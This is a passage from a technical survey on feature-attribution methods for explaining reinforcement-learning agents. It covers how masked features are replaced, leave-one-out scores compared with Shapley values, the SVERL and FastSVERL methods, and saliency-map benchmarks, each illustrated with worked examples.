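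Blur remains common in work on agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Greydanus and colleagues' blur but measures the change in one of the network's internal layers. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) studies a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. Its method blurs random combinations of squares on a 7-by-7 grid, using 100 masks at every time step, and scores each region by how much the predicted action changes.

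### Inputs the agent never meets

Many of these replacements produce an off-distribution input, meaning one unlike those the agent meets when it acts. Training adjusts the network's output on states the agent visits. Its output on other inputs is an unchecked by-product of that training and may not be sensible.

Masking a feature with zero can make its score depend on how the policy responds to an input the agent never receives. In the small policy's visited states, x1 never falls below 0.2. A second policy could follow the same formula for every x1 from 0.2 to 0.8 but have z = 5 when x1 is zero. The two policies would act identically in the visited states, yet masking x1 with zero gives a score of 0.358 for the first and -0.303 for the second, because the second policy's probability of "right" jumps to 0.993.

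With a simple formula, one can see the effect of setting a feature to zero. With a neural network, the output may change because the policy has lost information it needed or because the altered input is strange, and the importance score does not distinguish the two. Atrey and colleagues make this objection to pixel masks in general. A game draws its frames from an underlying state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and no state would produce a frame with a grey square or a local blur. They warn that the network's function may not be well defined on such images.

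In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which inputs are familiar. A good Cart Pole agent keeps the pole nearly upright, so it may have little recent experience of a 10-degree lean even though the rules allow one. A replacement value can therefore be physically possible but still off-distribution for a particular agent. Taking the value from states the agent has visited reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the value may never have occurred with the other features of the current state.

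### Marginal and conditional replacement

An explainer can draw replacement values from visited states in two main ways. Marginal replacement takes the hidden features' values from any visited state, whatever the visible features are. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that this amounts to repeating the explanation with many different fixed replacements and averaging the results. Conditional replacement uses only states that match the current one on the visible features. Papers often call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational". The two give the same scores if the features are independent.

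They differ when features are correlated. One example is the function f(X1, X2) = X1, which ignores X2. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) makes X2 equal to X1 with a fixed probability, set to 0.9 here. The table gives the average output in the state (1, 1) for each set of visible features.

| Visible features | Marginal | Conditional |
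|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the third row. When X1 is hidden and X2 is 1, conditional replacement fills in X1 = 1 nine times out of ten, because X1 and X2 are equal that often. Marginal replacement ignores X2 and fills in 0 or 1 equally often.

A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. With two features, there are two orders. Under marginal replacement, X2 adds nothing in either order, so it gets 0 and X1 gets the full 0.5. Under conditional replacement, X2 adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets 0.2 and X1 gets 0.3.

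Masking one feature at a time gives different results. Hiding X2 changes nothing under either approach, since X1 is still visible. Hiding X1 lowers the output by 0.5 under marginal replacement but only by 0.1 under conditional replacement, because X1 can usually be inferred from X2. If X2 always equalled X1, conditional replacement would give each feature a single-feature score of zero, and the output would appear to depend on nothing. Marginal replacement would keep X1's score of 0.5, but half of its draws would produce the state (0, 1), which could never occur.

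### The case for each side

Supporters of marginal replacement want to explain what the function does with its inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the marginal score as showing what would happen if somebody forced a feature to take another value, which is the natural question when debugging a model. The paper cites Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who argued that conditional replacement confuses association with causation and recommended marginal replacement for almost all uses. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the same disagreement in earlier work. Merrick and Taly found it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output, while Adler and colleagues saw detecting the indirect influence of such features as an advantage.

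Supporters of conditional replacement object to the impossible states that marginal replacement creates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Aas, Jullum and Løland, who worked on risk management and argued that marginal replacement evaluates a model at points real data never reach. Highly correlated features can then get implausibly large scores.

For reinforcement learning, Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach, although their framework allows either. Their main reason is that a change in the policy's output has no clear interpretation if the altered state is not valid. They also prove that, of all the rules that use only the visible features, the conditional average has the smallest expected squared difference from the original policy's action probabilities. They doubt that the guarantee of a zero score for unused features matters much, because a neural network usually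 makes some use of every input.

That last argument is the weakest of the three. Exact zeros may be rare in networks, but a network can use a feature very slightly, and conditional replacement can still give that feature a large score because of what it reveals about the others. Someone looking for a faulty input would want to distinguish features the network relies on from those that score highly mainly because they are informative about other features.

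The choice matters most when two features always occur together. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that follows road signs showing a direction and a distance. Its route has two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles", and it obeys both. Either feature is enough to identify the sign, so conditional replacement gives direction and distance equal credit of 0.25 for the right turn. Marginal replacement also uses the policy's response to "right, 2 miles", a sign that doesn't exist on this route. If the policy would follow the direction on that sign, direction gets 0.5 and distance gets 0. If the policy had learned to turn right at 10 miles and left at 2, the scores would be reversed, although the vehicle would drive the same way.

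This difference matters if the signs might change. A vehicle that relies on distance will take a wrong turn when somebody replaces the first sign with one that reads "right, 2 miles", and only the marginal scores show this risk in advance. If the signs will never change, the policy's response to the missing sign is an accident of training with no practical consequences. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) uses the common terms for this choice, calling marginal replacement "true to the model" and conditional replacement "true to the data".

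The slogan fits reinforcement learning less well because the agent produces its own data. A policy that always brakes before a bend creates a correlation between low speed and bends. Further training that changed how the agent drove between bends could change the conditional scores for its steering, even if the policy steered exactly as before.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also covers a compromise that keeps the marginal approach but uses only combinations of values that could occur. For the vehicle, this would exclude the sign "right, 2 miles", which is the only evidence that separates the two policies.

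### Estimating the conditional average

Conditional replacement is also much harder to do. Cart Pole's features are continuous, so even with XRL-Bench's large set of recorded states, an explainer that hides the pole's angle is unlikely to find another state with exactly the same values for the other three features. It has to accept near matches or build a statistical model of how the features vary together. *shapiq* (2024), a paper on a software library for Shapley methods, notes that a benchmark of techniques for doing this found that none was clearly best.

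This difficulty has left some confusion about what published scores mean, including those from SHAP, the best-known Shapley method. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that the original SHAP paper defined its scores with conditional averages but proposed computing them as if the features were independent, which in practice means marginal replacement. A study that says only that it used SHAP therefore leaves the kind of replacement unclear. Qian and colleagues explicitly use conditional averages to define their scores for compressed Atari features, because naive masking may create off-distribution states. For a deterministic policy, their formula averages the actions. This makes sense when there are two actions, coded as -1 and 1, but the average of nine joystick commands has no obvious meaning. Averaging the probability of each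 action avoids the problem.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network to estimate the conditional average. They take a visited state, replace a random set of its features with a value that never occurs in the task, and train the second network to predict the original policy's action probabilities for the unmasked state. States that look the same after masking can lead to different probabilities, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is what conditional replacement requires. The second network can handle this placeholder value because it was trained on it, and the original policy never receives it.

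They tested this on a version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to calculate the true averages exactly. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. For a probability, that still allows a typical error of nearly 0.1, which is larger than some of the importance scores in the examples above. In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training stabilized after about 1.2 million updates, but nobody can calculate the true averages, so the error can't be measured.

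The estimates were less accurate when the second network learned from states recorded during the agent's training, when the agent was still following earlier policies. Giving more weight to the actions that the final policy favours improved the estimates, but they remained worse than those learned from the final policy's own states. Beechey and Şimşek expect continuous states to be harder still, because recorded experience covers them only thinly. This concern applies even to a task as simple as Cart Pole, which has continuous states.

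### Does the replacement change which explainer looks best?

The fill also matters when researchers use masking to grade explanations. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested both black and random noise as fills on DQN agents for four Atari games. They began with a completely masked frame and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, starting with those that the saliency map ranked highest. A good map should quickly restore the agent's output for its original action, which gives a large area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered.

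The table shows the average areas for the Q-value over 1,000 states of Ms. Pacman. Occlusion is a simple explainer that covers one square patch at a time with a solid colour.

| Explainer | Black fill in the test | Random fill in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with grey patches | close to random order | 2.98 |
| LIME (three versions) | 2.47 to 2.83 | 0.46 to 0.67 |
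| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Random order of pixels | 0.53 | 0.85 |

When the test filled hidden pixels with black, occlusion with black patches ranked first. When the fill was random, it did worse than uncovering the pixels in random order. Switching from black to grey patches reversed the result. SARFA showed a similar pattern on a measure of how much better the chosen action was than the agent's alternatives. It did best on the black-fill test with black patches, but did much better on the random-fill test with blurred ones. Huber and colleagues had already searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that worked with both fills, yet no explainer did well on every test.

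The results vary widely between states (the winning score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2), so the small gaps in the table mean little. The reversal is much larger, and the grey patches also gave the best Q-value results on the random test in Frostbite and Space Invaders. In Breakout, however, LIME did best on most measures. Huber and colleagues had expected blurring to be less sensitive to the fill, which was partly why researchers had adopted it, but it also did well on the random test and badly on the black one. They concluded that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to a specific kind of disturbance, and that researchers must decide which kinds matter for their application. There seems to be no comparable test on reinforcement-learning agents from 2025 or 2026.

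The best recent evidence comes from image classifiers. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen tested saliency maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed the patches each map ranked highest, 5% of the image at a time, and measured the area under the network's confidence curve. A lower area is better, because removing the important patches should make the confidence fall quickly.

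They compared four ways to remove a patch. The first two replaced it with "black" or "white", values ten standard deviations below or above the average and outside the range of the test scans. The third, a milder version of black, used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, drops the patch from the network's computations, so no replacement value is necessary. It works only in transformers, networks that process an image as a set of patches. The table shows four of the explainers.

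| Explainer | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Random order of patches | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |

Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking depends on the replacement. The evidence that the top two explainers really change places is weak, because they differ by at most 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap. The comparison with removing patches in random order is more convincing. Random removal did about as well as the explainers when patches were blacked out, and slightly better than HiResCAM, but every explainer clearly beat it with attention masking. The researchers think that the extreme values create artefacts that disturb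 the network wherever they appear, which would explain why the removal order hardly matters. Their explanation also covers white patches, but the effect there is much weaker.

The study recommends attention masking, partly because it separates the explainers more clearly. The stronger argument is that attention masking adds no foreign values to the image. Clear separation doesn't prove that a test is right, since a flawed test can also produce large and consistent differences. The study covers one task and one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

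How far this applies to agents depends on the fill. Black is close to the background colour of most Atari games, so a black patch resembles an empty part of the screen, whereas the black in the MRI study was far outside the normal range. Huber and colleagues still found large reversals with the milder fill, so the problem isn't limited to extreme values. Attention masking could work for policies built on transformers. But Cart Pole agents and the DQN agents in the Atari tests use networks that have no patches to drop, so masking their inputs still requires a replacement value.

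## How is credit divided among features that act together?

An explainer that masks one feature at a time can miss features that matter, however well it chooses the replacement values. Suppose either of two features is enough for the policy to choose its action. If the explainer hides only one, the policy chooses the same action using the other. Both features therefore score zero, although hiding them together would change the action. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) raises this objection to "leave-one-out" scores, which come from masking one feature at a time.

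Partial overlap causes a milder version of the problem. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on forecasting, includes a test with two equally noisy copies of one signal. Leave-one-out credited the pair with only about half of what the two copies contributed together, because each copy largely covered for the loss of the other. *Feature Importance* (2023) gives a formula for linear models that shows why:

leave-one-out importance of x1 = (weight of x1)² × (average squared error when predicting x1 from the other features)

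As x1 becomes easier to predict from the other features, its importance falls towards zero, whatever its weight.

Leave-one-out can also give too much credit. *Shapley Sets* (2023) discusses the function X1 + 2·X2·X3, where the three features are independent and average zero. At the point (1, 1, 1) the output is 3. Replacing X1 with its average lowers the output by 1, and replacing either X2 or X3 lowers it by 2. The output is only 3 above its average, but the scores add up to 5 because X2 and X3 each get full credit for their product.

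### Two vehicles that behave alike

In Beechey and colleagues' road-sign example, a vehicle turns right at the first sign, "right, 10 miles". They describe two agents that could be driving it. Agent A follows the sign's direction if that direction is visible, and otherwise turns at random. Agent B turns right if it sees either the right arrow or the 10 miles, and otherwise turns at random. The table shows their probabilities of turning right.

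| Agent | Whole sign | Direction only | Distance only | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For Agent A, leave-one-out gives direction a score of 0.5 and distance a score of 0, which is reasonable. For Agent B, hiding either feature alone changes nothing, so both score 0. But hiding the whole sign lowers the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5, and the scores don't account for any of that drop.

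To compute Shapley values, the explainer starts with all features hidden and reveals them one at a time. It does this in both possible orders and averages how much each feature adds to the probability of turning right.

| Agent | Order | Direction adds | Distance adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | direction first | 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 - 1 = 0 |
| A | distance first | 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 - 0.5 = 0 |
| A | average | 0.5 | 0 |
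| B | direction first | 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 - 1 = 0 |
| B | distance first | 1 - 1 = 0 | 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 |
| B | average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The averages are the Shapley values. For the action "left", they have the opposite sign, because anything that raises the probability of a right turn lowers that of a left turn by the same amount.

The two agents do the same thing whenever they can see the whole sign, so they can't be told apart from records of their ordinary journeys. Their explanations differ because they would act differently if part of the sign were missing. A trained policy comes with only the "whole sign" column of the first table. The explainer must fill in the other columns by assumption, and that assumption can determine whether distance gets half the credit or none.

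### The formula and its four axioms

Lloyd Shapley published the general formula in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among players in a game. Here the players are features. If v(C) is the output when the policy knows only the set of features C, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = sum over all sets C without i of [ |C|! × (n - |C| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C with i) - v(C) ]

where n is the number of features and |C| is the number in the set. The factor in front is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. With two features it is always 1/2, as in the road-sign table.

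Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together, but none can alone. Removing a single party from a unanimous vote does not change the result, so leave-one-out would assign every party zero influence. In the Shapley calculation, the second party to join always completes the majority. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

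Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ for the small policy, z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2, whose features neither duplicate each other nor act independently. In the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), with zero as the replacement, masking one feature at a time gave scores of 0.358, -0.096 and 0, while the Shapley values are 0.347, -0.107 and 0. The Shapley values add up to 0.240, which is the difference between the probability of "right" with all the features (0.690) and with none (0.450). The leave-one-out scores add up to 0.262.

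The case for Shapley values rests on four axioms, or requirements for a fair division:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- Linearity: if an agent follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, each feature's score is the same 30/70 average of its scores under the two policies.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every set of other features.
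- Nullity: a feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any set of other features.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four axioms. Nullity does not follow from the other three, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Dividing the total equally among all the features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but violates nullity. For Agent A, it would give 0.25 to the distance, which that agent ignores.

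### Filling in the missing columns

Shapley's formula works with any v(C), so it doesn't help to choose one. Beechey and colleagues call their framework Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL). To explain behaviour, it defines v(C) as an average over the states the policy visits:

v(C) = sum over states s' of p(s' | known features) × π(s', a)

Here π(s', a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s'. The weight p is the fraction of visits to s' among all the agent's visits to states that match the known features. This is conditional replacement, with the replacement values taken from the agent's own experience.

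In one of their examples, an agent circles a grid of four squares and spends equal time in each. The state gives the square's number and its colour. The agent goes north from square 3 and west from square 4, and both squares are green. When the agent is in square 3, the number alone identifies the square, so the probability of going north is 1. The colour alone narrows the square to 3 or 4, so the probability is 0.5. With neither feature known, it is 0.25. The Shapley values for going north are 0.625 for the number and 0.125 for the colour. Leave-one-out would give the colour zero, because the number alone already gives a probability of 1. The colour also gets a Shapley value of 0.125 for going west, even though the agent never goes west from square 3, because knowing that the square is green makes west more likely too.

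The green squares show why this average has the smallest squared error of any rule based on the known features. A rule that sees only "green" must give the same probability g of going north in squares 3 and 4, while the policy's own probabilities are 1 and 0. The rule's mean squared error is ((1 - g)² + g²)/2. This is lowest at the average, g = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. The same holds in general. If μ is the average of π over the states that look alike, then for any rule g based on the known features,

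average of (π - g)² = average of (π - μ)² + average of (μ - g)²

The first term on the right is the policy's variation among states that look alike, which no such rule can reduce. The second term is zero only when g equals μ, so μ is the closest approximation to the original policy by this measure. Another rule could be closest under a different measure. For example, if the policy went north in two-thirds of the matching states and never in the rest, absolute error would be lowest at g = 1 instead of at μ = 2/3.

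The closest approximation to a policy may differ from what the agent would do with missing information. Either feature alone identifies the sign, so SVERL assumes that the vehicle would turn right on seeing only "10 miles". Agent B behaves this way, as Beechey and colleagues acknowledge. If Agent A were driving, SVERL would still give each feature 0.25, including the distance. For a trained network, which agent it resembles may be undefined until somebody specifies what input represents a missing feature.

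Beechey and colleagues prove that, under SVERL's definition, a feature's score for a given action always averages to zero over the states the policy visits. Direction, for example, gets 0.25 for "right" at the first sign and -0.25 at the second. For a global explanation, Qian and colleagues average the absolute values instead, which shows how much a feature matters overall but not whether its effect is positive or negative.

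### The cost of trying every set

With n features, leave-one-out needs n + 1 runs of the policy, while exact Shapley values need v(C) for all 2^n sets of features. Under SVERL, each v(C) is itself an average over states. There are 16 sets for Cart Pole's four features and about 141 trillion for the sepsis policy's 47. Beechey and colleagues say exact calculation is practical up to around the size of their Minesweeper game, which has 16 features, 65,536 sets and about 175,000 states.

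Limiting the calculation to small groups of hidden features would save time, but it would again miss features that can substitute for one another. If any one of three features is enough to produce the action, hiding any two of them does not change the action.

The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of the orders. Beechey and Şimşek decided against this because it requires new samples for every new state and whenever the policy changes. Their method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to estimate the scores for any state.

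### How FastSVERL learns the scores

FastSVERL uses two networks. The first, described earlier, estimates v(C) from masked states. The second takes a state and an action and outputs the Shapley values of all the features at once.

The Shapley network doesn't need to see correct Shapley values during training. It relies on a known result that Shapley values are the solution to a weighted least-squares problem. For every set C, the scores of the features in C should add up as nearly as possible to v(C) - v(nothing), while the scores of all the features together must match the total exactly. The weight of each set is proportional to

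(n - 1) / (number of sets of the same size × |C| × (n - |C|))

which is largest for sets that contain very few features or nearly all of them. During training, the method draws a state, an action and a set at random, with sets drawn in proportion to these weights, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error. It then enforces the total by adding the same amount to every score.

For Agent B, direction alone raises the probability of "right" by 0.5, and so does distance alone. A network fitted to these two facts would output 0.5 for each feature, which adds up to 1. The total should be 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.25 from each, giving each feature the correct credit of 0.25.

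Beechey and Şimşek checked the estimates against exact values in a small grid task and two versions of Mastermind. In the smaller version, with 53 states, the mean squared error of the Shapley values for expected return fell below 0.01. Estimates for action probabilities also had low error, in tasks of up to 15 features and more than 100,000 states. The Shapley network was less accurate when it learned from estimates of v(C) than from exact values, because errors in those estimates carried over to its output. The smaller game is an easier test than it sounds, because a count of the possible boards shows that the agent still has a guess to make in only 9 of the 53 states and the game is over in the other 44.

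The researchers then trained both networks on three much larger versions of Mastermind.

| Features | Possible states (at least) | Sets of features | Updates for the v(C) network | Updates for the Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 17 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 69 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

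The number of sets grows about 4,000-fold from the first row to the last, but the training effort hardly changes. The method therefore saves computation compared with exact calculation. The result is weaker evidence that the method works in huge state spaces, because the networks train only on states the policy visits. The largest version has 81 possible codes and at most 6 guesses, so a trained agent that always takes its greedy action can meet at most 81 × 6 = 486 different states. In a separate grid task, where the researchers varied the numbers of states and features independently, training effort grew with the number of states and depended little on the number of features.

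The Shapley network's final training losses, between 0.001 and 0.002, are also weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. The loss is an average over 81 actions, most of which have a probability near zero. A network that scored every feature zero would have a loss of at most 2/81, or about 0.025. Beechey and Şimşek also point out that a low loss shows only that the network fits the estimates of v(C), which may be wrong.

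They also found a way to do without the v(C) network. Whenever training the Shapley network requires v(C), the method picks one recorded state that matches the visible features and uses the policy's action probability there. This single value is a noisy substitute for an average, but training with squared error averages out the noise. In the smaller Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and gave results as accurate as those from exact values of v(C). It may work less well in large or continuous state spaces, because when most features are visible, the only recorded match may be the current state. Hiding the remaining features would then seem to have no effect.

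FastSVERL can also keep learning while the agent does. In a test on value estimates, errors rose sharply while the agent was improving quickly if the explanation networks got only one or two updates per agent update. Errors stayed fairly low with 10 or 50 updates, so keeping up with a changing policy takes considerable extra computation.

One published explanation from the largest game shows how hard the scores can be to interpret. The agent had made four guesses and was about to guess CCCB. The features of guesses 2 to 4 had the most influence, and those of the first guess had almost none. Beechey and Şimşek suggest that this fits a logical strategy, since guesses 2 to 4 show that the code consists of one B and three Cs, which makes the first guess redundant. But those guesses leave two possibilities, CCBC and CCCB. Only the first guess, AACA, rules out CCBC, because its feedback was one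 letter in the right place and none in the wrong place.

The low score could still be correct. The agent chose its later guesses in response to the first feedback, so they may reveal what that feedback was. The estimate may also be wrong, or the agent may have ignored the first guess and been lucky. The problem is too large for anyone to calculate the exact scores and find out. The study did not compare FastSVERL with other approximation methods or test whether its explanations help people.

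### What the axioms guarantee

Once someone has chosen v(C), the axioms guarantee a consistent division, but that division may not match how the network computes its output. Beechey and colleagues themselves warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning.

The Shapley formula splits the joint effect of features equally among them, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. In X1 + 2·X2·X3 at the point (1, 1, 1), X2 and X3 share the 2 from their product, so all three features get a Shapley value of 1. These values sensibly explain where the output of 3 came from. But *Shapley Sets* objects that the equal scores hide that changing X2 or X3 has twice the effect of changing X1. Its method would give X2 and X3 a single score as a group.

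A feature can also have a positive Shapley value when the policy would perform just as well without it. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which X2 is X1 plus noise, X3 is X2 plus noise, and the outcome is X3 plus more noise. Once X3 is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. Yet if v(C) is the amount of variation in the outcome that a set of features explains, averaging over all six orders gives X1 a value of 1/3, X2 a value of 5/6 and X3 a value of 11/6. Leave-one-out, which gives X1 and X2 zero, would be more useful to an engineer deciding which sensors a robot could do without, provided that only one sensor is removed at a time.

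Even developers of these methods can misread the scores. In the first version of their work, from 2023, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the scores of the x and y coordinates in a taxi-driving task and still found an interpretation for them. They later attributed the misreading to looking at only some of the feature combinations averaged into each score.

Beechey and colleagues suggest extending SVERL with other rules for dividing credit. Banzhaf values come from a different set of axioms, and a causal version of Shapley values gives the credit to the source when one feature determines another. Each would still need an assumption about how the agent behaves when features are missing, so switching rules would not settle whether Agent A or Agent B is driving.

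## Does a feature that changes the action also change the result?

A feature's Shapley value for an action doesn't show whether the action affects how well the agent does. Beechey and colleagues therefore score a feature's contribution separately for behaviour (the action), outcomes (the return that follows) and predictions (an estimate of that return, which may come from the agent's own value network or an outside observer).

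### Three sets of scores for one vehicle

In the road-sign example, the vehicle reaches its destination by turning right at the first junction and left at the second. Each move has a reward of -1, arriving earns an extra 10, and there is no discounting, so the return from the first junction is -1 - 1 + 10 = 8. Turning left at the first junction would have led to another route of the same length, also with a return of 8. The first sign therefore changes the vehicle's action without changing its return. A vehicle that couldn't see this sign and turned at random would get the same return, as long as it could read the later signs.

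At the second junction, the return is -1 + 10 = 9. A right turn there would take the vehicle off the map and end the episode with a return of -1. If the vehicle can't see the sign and turns at random, its expected return is (9 - 1)/2 = 4.

An observer who is estimating the return without seeing the sign doesn't know which junction the vehicle has reached, so the best estimate is the average of 8 and 9, which is 8.5. Seeing the first sign lowers the estimate to 8, and seeing the second raises it to 9.

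The table gives the Shapley values for a vehicle that can choose the correct turn from either feature (Agent B).

| Junction | Quantity explained | Sign visible | Sign hidden | Score of direction | Score of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| first | return | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| first | estimate of the return | 8 | 8.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
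| second | probability of turning left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| second | return | 9 | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| second | estimate of the return | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the vehicle followed only the direction (Agent A), direction would get all 5 points of return at the second junction and distance would get none. The scores at the first junction are negative because seeing the sign reveals that the vehicle is still far from its destination, not because the sign does any harm.

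A small version of Mastermind shows the same contrast. The code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess reduces the return by 1. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. The code must be AB or BA, so the next guess has an even chance of being right and the expected return is -0.5. The clue had large positive scores for the agent's next guess and for its return, because the agent needs it to guess well. Its score for the estimate was strongly negative, because the other possible clue would have meant a higher expected return. If the clue had been "no letters in the right place", the code would have had to be BB and the expected return would have been 0.

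A feature's scores for actions and for estimates always average zero over the states the policy visits, but its scores for the return may not. In the table, direction's scores for the return average (0 + 2.5)/2 = 1.25. Beechey and colleagues say it is still unclear how useful this average is.

### Masking a value network measures the estimate

When an explainer masks the input of a value network, the policy still receives every feature, so the agent takes the same action and collects the same return. The change in the network's output can therefore show only what the value estimate depends on. This applies to the value maps that Greydanus and colleagues made by blurring Atari frames, and to several studies that applied SHAP to value functions.

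Beechey and colleagues give an example from tic-tac-toe. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its expected return is zero in every state it visits. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block the third square or lose. An accurate value estimate is zero here too, so all nine squares score zero for their effect on the estimate. The opponent's two marks score highest for their effect on the return, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

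The reverse can happen too, as with the spare life that affects the estimate but not the agent's choice.

### Computing the return from partial information

To score features by their effect on the return, SVERL needs to know what return the agent would get if it knew only some of them. It assumes that the agent has partial information in the state being explained and full information everywhere else. For a set C of visible features in state s, the expected return can be estimated in four steps:

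1. Pick a state that matches s on the features in C, in proportion to how often the agent visits it.
2. Draw an action from the policy's probabilities in that matching state.
3. Take this action in the real state s, then let the agent follow its normal policy until the episode ends. If it comes back to s, repeat the first two steps there.
4. Average the returns over many runs.

An action from the matching state may be unavailable in s, such as marking an occupied square in tic-tac-toe. SVERL sets the probability of such actions to zero and scales up the probabilities of the others.

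If the agent can't return to s within the episode, the result simplifies to

return(C) = sum over actions a of π(a given C) × Q(s, a)

where π(a given C) is the probability of each action when the agent knows only C. At the second junction, with nothing visible, this gives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (-1) = 4. At the first, it gives 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8. Hiding a feature therefore changes the return only if it shifts probability between actions with different Q-values.

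The formula also suggests a calculation that needs less computation for agents with a Q-network. The explainer can use the masked state to find the action the agent would choose, then look up that action's Q-value in the unmasked state. Iyer and colleagues' object-masking score instead keeps the action fixed and masks the state used for its Q-value. The lookup depends on accurate Q-values, though, and a network may be unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes. Running the environment avoids this problem but needs a simulator and many episodes. Beechey and colleagues estimated the returns in Minesweeper by running simulated games.

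Hiding features in only one state isolates what they contribute there, but it doesn't show what would happen if a sensor failed permanently. If the vehicle could see neither sign and happened to turn right at the first junction, its expected return from the start would be -1 + 4 = 3 instead of 8. SVERL gives the first sign a score of zero for the return, which is correct when only that sign is hidden.

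### Following a feature to later actions

A feature can also affect what the agent does several steps later. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) traces these effects with a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each feature and action from its direct causes plus a noise term. The user supplies a diagram of what causes what, and the method learns the equations from recorded episodes.

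To score a feature, the method first finds the noise values that make the equations reproduce the recorded state and action. It then changes the feature by a small amount δ and recalculates everything that depends on it, with the same noise. The score is

importance = |new action - original action| / δ

averaged over an increase and a decrease. To measure effects on later actions, the researchers join several copies of the model, one for each time step, and let the change pass from one copy to the next.

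In Blackjack, the state consists of the player's total, whether the player has an ace that can count as 11, and the dealer's visible card. Wang and colleagues used a version of the score based on Q-values to measure how changes at earlier steps affected the decision at step 4. The player's total had about the same importance at every earlier step, because an extra point early in the game usually carries through to the final total. Earlier actions mattered more the closer they were to the decision.

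Ordinary masking leaves the other features unchanged, whereas this method lets them respond. In one task, a car must reach a point as fast as possible and stop there. Its policy accelerates until the remaining distance is just enough to brake, then brakes. The policy ignores the distance already travelled, so a saliency method would give that feature a score of zero. The causal method gives the distance travelled and the distance remaining the same peak score of 0.502, since moving the car forward changes both. Wang and colleagues consider this the more meaningful result. It does show what would happen if the car were somewhere else, but zero is the correct score for an engineer who wants to know whether a faulty reading of the distance travelled would affect the car.

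### False zeros

A small δ can make an important feature look irrelevant. If the change is too small to make the agent switch actions, the feature's score is zero, just as it would be if the policy ignored the feature. In Blackjack, Wang and colleagues changed the player's total by one point, the smallest possible change, and the total's importance was zero at most steps, even though any sensible player would take it into account.

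The small policy z = 3\*x1 + x2 - 0.2 shows how this happens. In the state (0.5, -0.5, 1.0), z is 0.8 and the greedy action is "right". It switches to "left" only if x1 falls by more than 0.267. If "left" counts as 0 and "right" as 1, x1 gets these scores:

| δ | Action after a decrease | Action after an increase | Score of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | right | right | 0 |
| 0.3 | left | right | 1.67 |
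| 0.5 | left | right | 1 |

As δ grows, the score first jumps from zero, then falls because the formula divides the same change of action by a larger number. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with the car, where a larger δ gave non-zero scores at more time steps but lowered the peak. They warn against comparing scores computed with different values of δ.
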